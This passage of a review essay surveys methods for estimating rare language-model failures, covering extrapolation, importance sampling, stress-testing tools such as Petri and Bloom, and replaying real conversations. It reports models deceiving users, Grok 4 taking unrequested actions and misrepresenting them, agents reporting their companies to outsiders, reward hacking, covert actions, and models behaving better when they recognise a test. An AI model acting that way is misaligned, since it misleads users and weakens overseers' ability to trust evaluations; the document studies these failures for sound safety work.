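The baseline does badly because typical queries provide little information about the riskiest ones. It also tends to underestimate risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it because it makes a system look safer than it is.

The extreme-value forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When Jones and colleagues forecast the misuse risk of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were that close. These are good results for such a small test, but the errors can be very large. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors may not matter, because some of the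 true probabilities were as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, and confusing that with 10⁻³⁵ wouldn't change anyone's decision. The forecast and true probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average.

A tenfold error matters more when the forecast is near the point where a developer would act. If the forecast is seven failures, the true expected number could be 0.7 or 70. Such a forecast may be precise enough for deciding whether to add a filter that disrupts few users, but it is probably too vague for choosing between two models with similar safety records.

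These tests also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 queries. They sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted how many contained a keyword that indicated the dangerous information. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, and were right 75% of the time about when the riskiest query would have more than a 50% chance of producing an answer with the keyword.

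However, repeated sampling removes much of the method's computational advantage. Sampling a hundred answers to each of 1,000 queries takes as much computation as sampling one answer to each of 100,000 queries, at which point a developer could run the whole deployment as a test. The method is most useful when the developer can calculate elicitation probabilities directly, or when realistic queries are hard to obtain. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping sampling early for queries unlikely to be among the ten riskiest.

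The researchers also tried the method on behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular application, and gave Claude multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The method's lead was smaller where forecasting matters most, on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the bad option the more likely choice. There the average error was 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline. Choosing a bad option in a quiz may also be a weak predictor of what an agent would do with real tools.

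The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries because that requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but nobody has billions of graded queries to check this against. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so new kinds of users, or attackers who adapt to the model, could make the forecast wrong at any scale.

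### When the test misses a cluster

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed when the forecasts will be too high or too low. The method assumes that the logarithm of *S*(ψ) becomes a straight line at high scores and that the test is large enough to include queries from the straight part. They split the forecast error into components that depend on these assumptions and one that doesn't.

The component that depends only on the number of scores in the line and the relative size of the deployment raises the forecast on average, which is a safer error than lowering it. With ten scores, it does so for deployments from a few times to 10,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues also saw overestimates when they used forecasts to choose which model should write attack prompts, and the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

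The shape of the distribution can strengthen or weaken this bias. If very high scores are scarcer than a straight line implies, the forecast is even further above the truth, but if they are more common, the two errors partly cancel. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several scores on a million real ChatGPT conversations, including the length of the assistant's turns and the output of a toxicity classifier. The shapes differed greatly between scores and between test sizes, so a correction that works for one kind of failure may not work for another.

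The more serious problem arises when a small group of queries fails far more often than the rest. Suppose that, in addition to the queries in the earlier example, 1 in 5,000 queries belongs to a cluster that fails 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has about an 82% chance of missing the cluster. If it does, the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be about seven failures, although the cluster would add about 18 more. The forecast would also put the failure probability of the riskiest query in 100,000 at 13%, far below the cluster's 90%.

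The shape of the observed tail contains no information about queries that behave differently from everything in the test. Extrapolation therefore doesn't remove the limit set by the rule of three, and a cluster missing from a test of 1,000 queries could still make up almost 0.3% of all queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum built this situation into two small experiments. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret, and a few prompts written by an optimisation algorithm were especially good at extracting it. In the other, an agent moved through a grid, and a few of the possible layouts were full of traps. A test set contained 0.15 of these dangerous layouts on average and a deployment about three, so the test would miss them 86% of the time and the deployment would include at least one 95% of the time. In an example with one password, the line predicted a worst score equivalent to a 35%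 chance of leaking it, but the true worst case was 93%.

They then trained the models to make the forecasts more accurate. The first version of the training often did this by raising the actual risk of failure. In the password illustration, the forecast and the actual risk of a leak both ended up at about 98%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any change that would raise the risk on a query. With this restriction, the training reduced the squared forecast error in the password game about 60-fold, while ordinary safety training and a simple correction of the forecast each reduced it less than 20-fold. The restricted training also made the worst leaks about as unlikely as ordinary safety training did, and it changed the model's other behaviour much less.

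In the grid experiment, the new training improved the forecasts 14-fold, compared with 15-fold for ordinary training, and did better only after a further correction. Both experiments were small, and the main language model had only 0.6 billion parameters. The training data also included dangerous prompts of the same kind, aimed at other passwords. A developer who has never found a dangerous cluster can't include it in the training, so the method doesn't yet help with the clusters that are hardest to anticipate.

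### How often a refused request gets an answer

Jones and colleagues' forecasts start from the elicitation probability of each query, which is hard to measure when it is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied this measurement problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and used no tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they recorded the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random answers. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

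| Model | Single likeliest answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 both look very safe when each request is answered only once. With repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 74% of requests, nearly three times as many as Phi-4. A request counts if even one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so the 74% doesn't mean that the model usually complies.

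The grader's mistakes could inflate these figures. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to get at least one harmful answer even from a perfectly safe model. But the same grader flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, which suggests a false alarm rate of at most about 1 in 50,000 for that model. False alarms can therefore explain most of the Llama result only if the grader wrongly flags harmless answers from Llama far more often.

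### Sampling from a less safe model

Ten thousand answers per request are too many for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. They sample from a less safe version of the same model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and correct for the difference between the two versions.

The correction gives each sampled answer *x* a weight,

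*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model would write exactly this answer and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the less safe version would. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each, so anyone with access to both models can calculate *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) by multiplying these probabilities. If the less safe version writes an answer once in a million attempts and the original once in two billion, the weight is 0.0005. The estimate adds up the weights of the harmful answers and divides by the total number of samples *k*:

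estimated probability = (1/*k*) Σ *w*(*xᵢ*)*h*(*xᵢ*),

where *h*(*xᵢ*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

If 100 of 500 answers from the less safe version are harmful, and those 100 have an average weight of 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would contain 0.05 harmful ones on average, and there is about a 95% chance they would contain none.

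The estimate is right on average as long as the less safe version can produce every answer that the original can, but a single estimate may still be far off. If one of the 100 harmful answers had a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.0005, the estimate would almost double. In theory, the best version to sample from would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the probability the researchers want, and one sample would be enough. Nobody can build this version without already knowing that probability, so Angell and colleagues look for an approximation that writes many harmful answers while staying close to the original model.

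Keeping the less safe version close to the original matters because a very unsafe model may write harmful answers that the original would almost never give. Those answers would have weights near zero, so even hundreds of them would add little to the estimate. The less safe version may also miss one of the ways the original fails. If that kind of failure accounts for half of the original's failures, a typical estimate will be about half the true value, and the error can't be detected from the samples.

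On the tests for harmful answers, hallucination and sycophancy, importance sampling matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. The advantage was greatest for the rarest failures. The hallucination and sycophancy tests used only 20 questions each. These were leading questions, because ordinary ones would have produced too few failures to check the method.

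That difficulty affects the whole validation. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, which produce about ten failures if the true rate is 0.1%. Ten failures are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, which would be about 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no direct test on this scale can confirm.

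### From one wording to many

A very low estimated failure rate may apply only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewrite most likely to produce one. Because 19% was the highest of the 25 estimates, a typical rewrite makes less difference. Still, users phrase the same question in many ways, and some wordings can produce harmful answers far more often than the one tested.

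The developer therefore needs many queries and a good estimate for each one. The developer can use importance sampling to measure the elicitation probabilities with less computation, then use extreme value theory to extrapolate from them to a larger deployment. Angell and colleagues tried a related combination on 7,725 rewritten requests. They used 30% of the requests to predict how likely the rest were to include one above a given level of risk, and the predictions were close.

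This was a fairly easy test because the simulated deployment was only a little more than twice the size of the test set, and the random split probably put rewrites of the same request in both. The result supports combining the methods, but it doesn't show that the combination would work for a deployment a thousand times larger with requests on new subjects.

### Estimating risk from a network's internals

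Importance sampling still has to produce examples of the failure. This may be impossible if the failure requires a very specific input, or if an AI system deliberately behaves well whenever it suspects a test. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action without finding any input that causes one.

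One approach is to look for internal conditions that would together produce the failure. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 features in the network to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the probability of all 20 being active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could find such a rare failure by sampling, but a researcher can calculate its probability from the frequency of each feature, which is easy to measure. The same approach might expose a system that pretends to be safe. Even if the system almost always recognises a test, it would have a small chance of making a mistake, which could make its estimated risk noticeably higher than that of a safe system.

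One version of the approach starts with a mathematical description of the inputs, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, and calculates approximately how each layer of the network changes it. The final stage is a detector, another network that classifies the action as catastrophic or not, and the calculation gives the probability of a catastrophic result. The centre acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to build a detector with the properties this requires.

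It also reports that its methods had not surpassed importance sampling in experiments, and that layer-by-layer calculation has a fundamental flaw, because it loses track of how the network computed something. For example, a network might calculate a complicated yes-or-no value in one layer, calculate it again in the next, and check whether the two match. They always match, but a calculation that treats them as unrelated puts the chance of a match at 50%. An error like this in a safety estimate could give a 50% chance to a failure that is certain to happen, or miss a risk completely.

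In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024), at the same centre, directly compared estimation methods. They fed random strings of tokens from eight sources to three very small language models with one, two or four layers, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion samples per source, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

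Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, their importance sampling looks for rare inputs. It draws inputs more likely to produce the target token and reweights them to match the original source. The alternatives estimate the probability from the model's internal state. One splits each internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from one run with the second part from another, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. If a failure requires both parts to be extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 runs, the real runs will probably never show both at once. The combinations will include about 43 such cases, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in 100 million if the parts are independent. If they tend to be extreme together, the true probability could be far higher than this estimate.

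Importance sampling did better overall than the methods based on internal states, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in internal states because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the failure, and developers already search for such inputs to train against. An estimate that doesn't need these inputs could let developers reduce the risk of failures they can't find examples of.

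More recent work from the centre is encouraging but further from real systems. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple, untrained networks with random weights. Their method carries forward each layer's averages, the correlations between its values, and measures of how far the values depart from a bell curve. They proved that, for networks of fixed depth and a small enough target error, the method is faster than ordinary sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient, and its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer.

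This is evidence that calculation can beat ordinary sampling in some networks, but Wu and colleagues didn't compare it with importance sampling. Trained networks also have structure that random weights lack, and the 2024 proposal warned that treating a trained network as random would produce a terrible estimate. The new method requires a precise mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for a board game but not for the things people ask a chatbot.

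### Reaching a rare event in steps

Another family of methods breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an event happens once in a billion runs, a researcher might define nine stages leading to it, each reached by one-tenth of the runs that reached the previous stage. The researcher keeps the runs that reach a stage, makes varied copies of them, and continues from there. Each stage's probability is easy to measure, and multiplying all nine gives the probability of the rare event.

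In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied this technique to the internal states of Wu and Hilton's small models. They measured progress by how close the target token was to becoming the model's top choice. They acknowledge that the procedure may reach internal states that no actual text would produce.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns the measure of progress, so a person doesn't need to design it. In an experiment on jailbreaks, the paper reports an average error of 2.6% when at least 1 in 1,000 cases was adversarial. But the reference values used to calculate that error had an average margin of error of about 28%, so the experiment can't establish that the method is that accurate.

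Physicists and chemists have long used related techniques to simulate unlikely events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts these techniques to whole texts generated by a language model. With eight million generated texts, the researchers could study properties they estimate occur once in a hundred trillion. According to Angell and colleagues, these experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple children's stories. Readability changes gradually, so a search can move towards extreme values in small steps. This may not work for a safety failure that happens without gradual signs, since an agent about to delete a database may behave like any other agent until it sends the command.

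### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Researchers must decide how to score errors before they can say which method is best, and ordinary measures of error work poorly for tiny probabilities. If the true probability is 1 in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.000001, but it could lead a developer to ignore the risk.

Wu and Hilton therefore used a score that depends on the ratio *r* of the true probability to the estimate:

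*r* − ln *r* − 1.

A perfect estimate scores zero. Underestimates are penalized more heavily than overestimates, so an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, which is a problem because importance sampling often returns zero when it finds no example. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have these probabilities in practice, since they are what the method is supposed to find.

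Parulekar and Liu's replacement gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When both errors counted about equally, their step-by-step method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third with the method that recombines internal states. The recombination method overtook the step-by-step method when underestimates counted much more, because recombination usually gives estimates that are too high.

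Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens and lost much of the advantage they had in Wu and Hilton's comparison. The Alignment Research Center's admission may therefore have been a little too pessimistic, at least for small models. The comparison is also uncertain at the lowest probabilities. Even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event, so the value treated as true has a standard error of about 48%.

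How heavily to penalize overestimates and underestimates depends on what the estimate is for. A developer deciding whether to release a model that could help someone make a weapon should worry mainly about estimates that are too low. A developer deciding which of a hundred minor faults to fix first needs to avoid both kinds of error about equally, because it will work on the wrong faults if some risks are exaggerated.

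### What each method has to assume

All these methods need fewer samples than direct counting because they replace some of the missing data with assumptions.

| Method | Information it needs | Main assumption | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The elicitation probability of each test query | The test includes every important cluster of risky queries | The forecast is too low |
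| Importance sampling of answers | The probability of each answer under both versions of the model | The less safe version fails in the same ways as the original | The estimate is usually too low |
| Step-by-step methods | A measure of how close a run is to failure | Runs approach the failure gradually | The procedure may never reach the failure |
| Estimation from internals | The network's weights and a mathematical description of the inputs | The approximations capture how the parts of the network depend on each other | The estimate can be wrong in either direction |

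Who can use these methods depends on access to the model. A regulator or outside researcher who can only send queries could still extrapolate, but would have to sample repeatedly. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, so for a closed model, only the developer or someone the developer gives access can use it.

Extrapolation is currently the most useful of these methods for a whole deployment, because it is the only one researchers have tested on large commercial models across tens of thousands of queries. Importance sampling is better suited to narrower questions, such as how often a model will give dangerous instructions in response to a single request. The main evidence for estimating from a model's internals still comes from tiny or untrained networks.

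A developer can be more confident in an estimate when two methods that rely on different assumptions agree. But extrapolation and importance sampling would usually start from the same list of queries and use the same grader. If the list contains no letters to landlords, or the grader can't recognise an invented legal deadline, both methods will miss the problem and their agreement will mean very little.

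The methods are also largely untested on long conversations and agents. Angell and colleagues describe how importance sampling could cover a conversation of several turns, with a simulated user writing the replies, but they haven't tried it. For an agent, the simulation would also have to include files, passwords and error messages. An estimate based only on the original request at PocketOS would have left out the credential mismatch and the token.

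## Stress tests that search for failures on purpose

An estimate based on a list of queries can't cover a failure that nothing on the list suggests. Stress tests are one way to search for such failures. One confirmed case proves that a failure exists, but a stress test, unlike a representative sample, doesn't by itself show how often the failure occurs in use.

### Searching for the likeliest accident

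Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) found a way to keep some information about likelihood in the search. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, they tested a simulated version of ACAS X, a system then in development that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Random simulation seldom produces a near collision, so their method lets a search algorithm choose what happens at each moment, such as how a pilot responds to a warning, and rewards the algorithm for bringing the planes too close together.

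The algorithm also receives a higher reward for likely events than for unlikely ones. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the algorithm can add the logarithms of those probabilities and look for the near collision with the highest total. This steers the search away from improbable cases in which both pilots do something absurd.

The method needs a model of how likely each event is. Engineers have such models for pilots and sensors, but nobody has a comparable one for what a person will type into a chatbot. People who stress-test language models therefore have to judge whether a scenario is realistic themselves, or use another language model to judge it.

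### The steps of an automated audit

Developers have long used red teams, groups of people who try to provoke failures before the public does. The work is slow because someone has to build each scenario, talk to the model and read the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that uses language models to do much of this work.

A researcher chooses a behaviour and describes a scenario in a short instruction. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user is a hospital patient who believes the doctor is poisoning them but says nothing clearly implausible. A model called the auditor then plays the patient and adapts to the replies of the model under test, called the target. If the target is an agent, the auditor also invents the target's files and the results of its actions. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. Another model, the judge, scores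 the transcript, and the researcher reads the most worrying ones and revises the instruction. People still supply most of the ideas, since Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch.

The third version of Petri came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted other developers to find the results credible. It has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 scoring dimensions, including sycophancy and evaluation awareness, and more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each.

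Petri searches broadly for problems, and *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for studying one behaviour in depth. A model first works out what the behaviour consists of and how it might appear, then writes many scenarios that could elicit it. An auditor plays these through, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Bloom reports the elicitation rate, which is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Bloom now runs on Petri's framework, and Meridian Labs tells users in *Petri Bloom* to cite results with the full configuration, because a different configuration produces different scenarios.

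The scenarios are designed to provoke the behaviour, and each conversation ends when the auditor succeeds or runs out of turns. The elicitation rate, like other stress-test results, therefore doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### What the searches found

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for best, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates, most often in extreme scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best in these and rarely deceived users or cooperated with misuse. Grok 4 repeatedly took unrequested actions and then misrepresented them when questioned.

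Anthropic warns that these scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many scenarios give the model an occasion to misbehave. If a model lies in 10 of the original 111 scenarios, its score is 9%. If the 70 scenarios added later give it no occasion to lie, its score falls to 5.5% although its behaviour hasn't changed. Comparisons between models on the same scenarios are more informative.

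Even comparisons between models can depend on the test's settings. Gupta and colleagues measured how much four Claude models favoured options connected with themselves when they were supposed to judge neutrally. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, which agreed with Anthropic's earlier tests. But the order of the other three changed considerably depending on how much reasoning the auditor did. I would trust the finding about Sonnet 4.5 but put little weight on the order of the others.

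Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, looks for behaviours so rare that tests before release are likely to miss them. In its 2025 work, summarised on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, it used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to train agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour in open models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5. An agent looking for a very rare behaviour almost never earns a reward, which makes training difficult. Transluce dealt with this by sampling answers from a separate model and calculating a lower limit on how likely the target model is to show the behaviour, as the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains.

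The simplest limit of this kind uses the same two probabilities as importance sampling. If the separate model writes only failing answers, then

log P(failure) ≥ average of log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is the target's probability of writing answer *x* and *q*(*x*) is the separate model's. Suppose one prompt gives a limit of 1 in a million and a reworded one gives 1 in 100,000. A hundred answers to either would almost certainly contain no failure, but the agent can tell that the second prompt is more promising.

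*WeirdChat*, a later Transluce project (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, each triggered by a single message. These messages can look ordinary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. Inkling made a sexual advance to someone asking about grout cleaner, and Nemotron 3 Ultra described serious self-injury to someone who wanted a ritual to seal a promise with a friend.

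Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many more answers to these prompts. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of answers and others in nearly all of them. These rates apply to prompts that the search had selected, so they don't show how many people write anything similar. But the catalogue weakens the idea that severe failures need a strange request.

### Checking the judge and the auditor

A search makes a grader's mistakes worse because it steers toward whatever the grader wrongly counts as a failure. An early version of Transluce's self-harm judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a failure. People therefore labelled transcripts by hand over several rounds, and a model revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched the human labels.

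| | Target models | Size of the test | Check on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri (2025) | 14 | 111 scenarios, each with 5 auditors | 5 judges compared with one another |
| Bloom | 16 | 4 behaviours, 300 conversations per model for each | 40 transcripts labelled by hand |
| WeirdChat | 6 | over 1,300 patterns, 175,000 transcripts | several rounds of human labels |

On Bloom's 40 transcripts, the scores of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean the same order. That is good agreement, but the sample is small, and Gupta and colleagues had refined the instructions partly by studying Claude models' mistakes. Judges can also score related models too favourably. To limit this bias, Anthropic averaged the first Petri scores over five judges. It found that GPT-5 had rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges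 had.

An accurate judge can't detect a failure that the auditor never triggers. Researchers can measure how often the auditor misses failures by planting flaws and checking whether it finds them. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten quirks, such as flattery, and Bloom clearly separated the altered models from the ordinary ones for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one.

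Hidden flaws are harder to find. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that had to uncover a goal researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 13% of single investigations, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many. A single clean audit by this agent would have been very weak evidence that the model had no hidden goal. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, since auditors have many chances to notice a quirk that a model shows all the time.

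### Failures that training leaves behind

Once a red team has found a failure, the developer can use adversarial training, which trains the model until the same input no longer causes the failure. The Alignment Research Center gives three reasons why dangerous failures can remain after adversarial training. Users may try inputs that the testers never considered, and attackers may put more effort into the search than the testers did. An AI system might also deliberately avoid harmful actions when it suspects that it is in training.

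Suppose 100 kinds of input cause a model to fail, and a red team's methods can find 60 of them. After training fixes those 60, the same red team searches again and finds nothing. The model has improved, but the team would find nothing whether or not the other 40 still cause failures.

The centre suggests treating a red team as a process that generates inputs, and asking how likely that process is to produce one that causes a catastrophic failure. A team that has found no such input may still have a small chance of finding one on each attempt, and a developer could try to estimate that chance with the methods for rare probabilities. The estimate would not cover attackers who work differently from the red team.

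### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most if the model then behaves better than it would in real use, because the test will make it look safer than it is. This problem is specific to stress tests of capable models, since aircraft software doesn't behave differently just because it is in a simulator.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3%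 for o4-mini.

But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the trained model recognises the test, and assume that it never acts covertly in those runs. If *u* is its rate of covert actions in the others, the measured rate is

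*m* = (1 − *a*)*u*.

With *m* = 0.4%, if the model recognised the test in half of the runs, its unobserved rate would be 0.8%, still a large improvement on 13%. If it recognised the test in 90% of them, the rate would be 4%. Recognition could explain the whole fall only if the model recognised the test in about 97% of runs and behaved as badly as before in the rest. The training therefore probably did help, but the true reduction may be smaller than 30-fold.

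To make its tests harder for models to recognise, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios for Petri 2.0 and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47%. Models may also recognise a test without saying so, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about how much the changes affected that.

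Making the scenarios more realistic left misbehaviour at about the same level for most models. Several took fewer unrequested actions, but in the transcripts some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it was hidden among mundane details.

Results for newer models differ. Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 report more misaligned behaviour when evaluation awareness is reduced, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2026) and Lindner and colleagues (2026) associate lower awareness with less concerning behaviour in other models. Developers therefore can't apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness to test scores and have to measure its effect for each model.

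### Artificial scenarios and real edge cases

Critics doubt that a model's behaviour in an invented scenario is good evidence of how it would behave in a real one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make this objection to tests that ask a language model to describe its values or say what it would do in a hypothetical situation. An agent in use can carry out the action, which makes it far more dangerous than a model that only describes it, and the agent's answers to a questionnaire may not predict what it does. Petri avoids part of this problem because it tests how the target uses tools, though the results of the target's actions are still invented.

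Anthropic's own experiments give the critics some support. Anthropic placed models as agents in fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the companies' files. Some models tried to report their company to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly playing a role in a story. But they reported harmless acts less often than real wrongdoing, so role-playing can't explain all of the reports.

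The auditor's writing can also reveal that a conversation is a test. In the first version of Petri, the simulated users asked almost six times as many questions per message as real users and used the word "curious" 233 times as often.

Testers can best respond by making the artificial parts more realistic and checking whether the behaviour changes. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target inside real coding software, with its usual instructions and tool definitions. In a related experiment on reward hacking, Anthropic gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the audit 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, which is some evidence that the less realistic audits had measured it fairly well. However, even the improved audits were recognisable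 more often than not.

Stress tests cannot remove every clue that a scenario is a test. Anthropic distinguishes avoidable clues, such as a user who behaves implausibly, from clues that are part of the situation itself, such as unusual authority or conflicting goals. A test of how a model handles conflicting goals has to include them. Real edge cases can contain the same clues, so a model might mistake a real emergency for a test. That would help the user if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, but a model that decides nothing is real could also become careless.

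How well a stress test represents real edge cases depends on the failure. The WeirdChat prompts are single messages that anyone could send, so sending one to the same model is a realistic test. A test that uses a simulated company with a planted scandal requires much more trust in the simulation. To test for an accident like the one at PocketOS, an auditor could invent a credential mismatch and leave a powerful token in a file, but only if a researcher had thought of that combination or the auditor found it by chance.

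These tests can also miss routine errors. Gupta and colleagues say that Bloom is better suited to testing for behaviours such as sycophancy and deception than for objective correctness, because the judge may not know the right answer. The invented deadline in the letter to the landlord is an error of correctness.

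## Replaying real conversations before a model's release

Stress tests use invented scenarios, but a developer whose older model is already in use also has millions of real conversations. In Deployment Simulation, a method developed at OpenAI, a new model answers messages that people originally sent to its predecessor. Williams and colleagues use this method to forecast how often failures will occur after release, but they still recommend stress tests for the rare and severe ones.

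### How a replay works

The developer draws a random sample of user messages from the older model's recent traffic. For each message, it deletes everything that came after and has the new model write the next reply. If the letter to the landlord were in the sample, the new model would get the same letter and the same request to make it more polite.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has tracked. The developer adds any it wants to track to its list, then finalizes the grader's instructions for each kind of failure. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real traffic, and the developer compares the share they flag with the forecast.

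Freezing the graders keeps the developer from adjusting them until the forecast looks accurate. But if a grader misses half the failures in both samples, the forecast can match the measured outcome exactly while both are half the true prevalence.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

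For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. Some definitions are narrow. A reply counts as containing fabricated facts only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue, so a legal deadline that the model invents but treats as real wouldn't count.

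The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, shortly before the release. It later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Forecasting the direction of change

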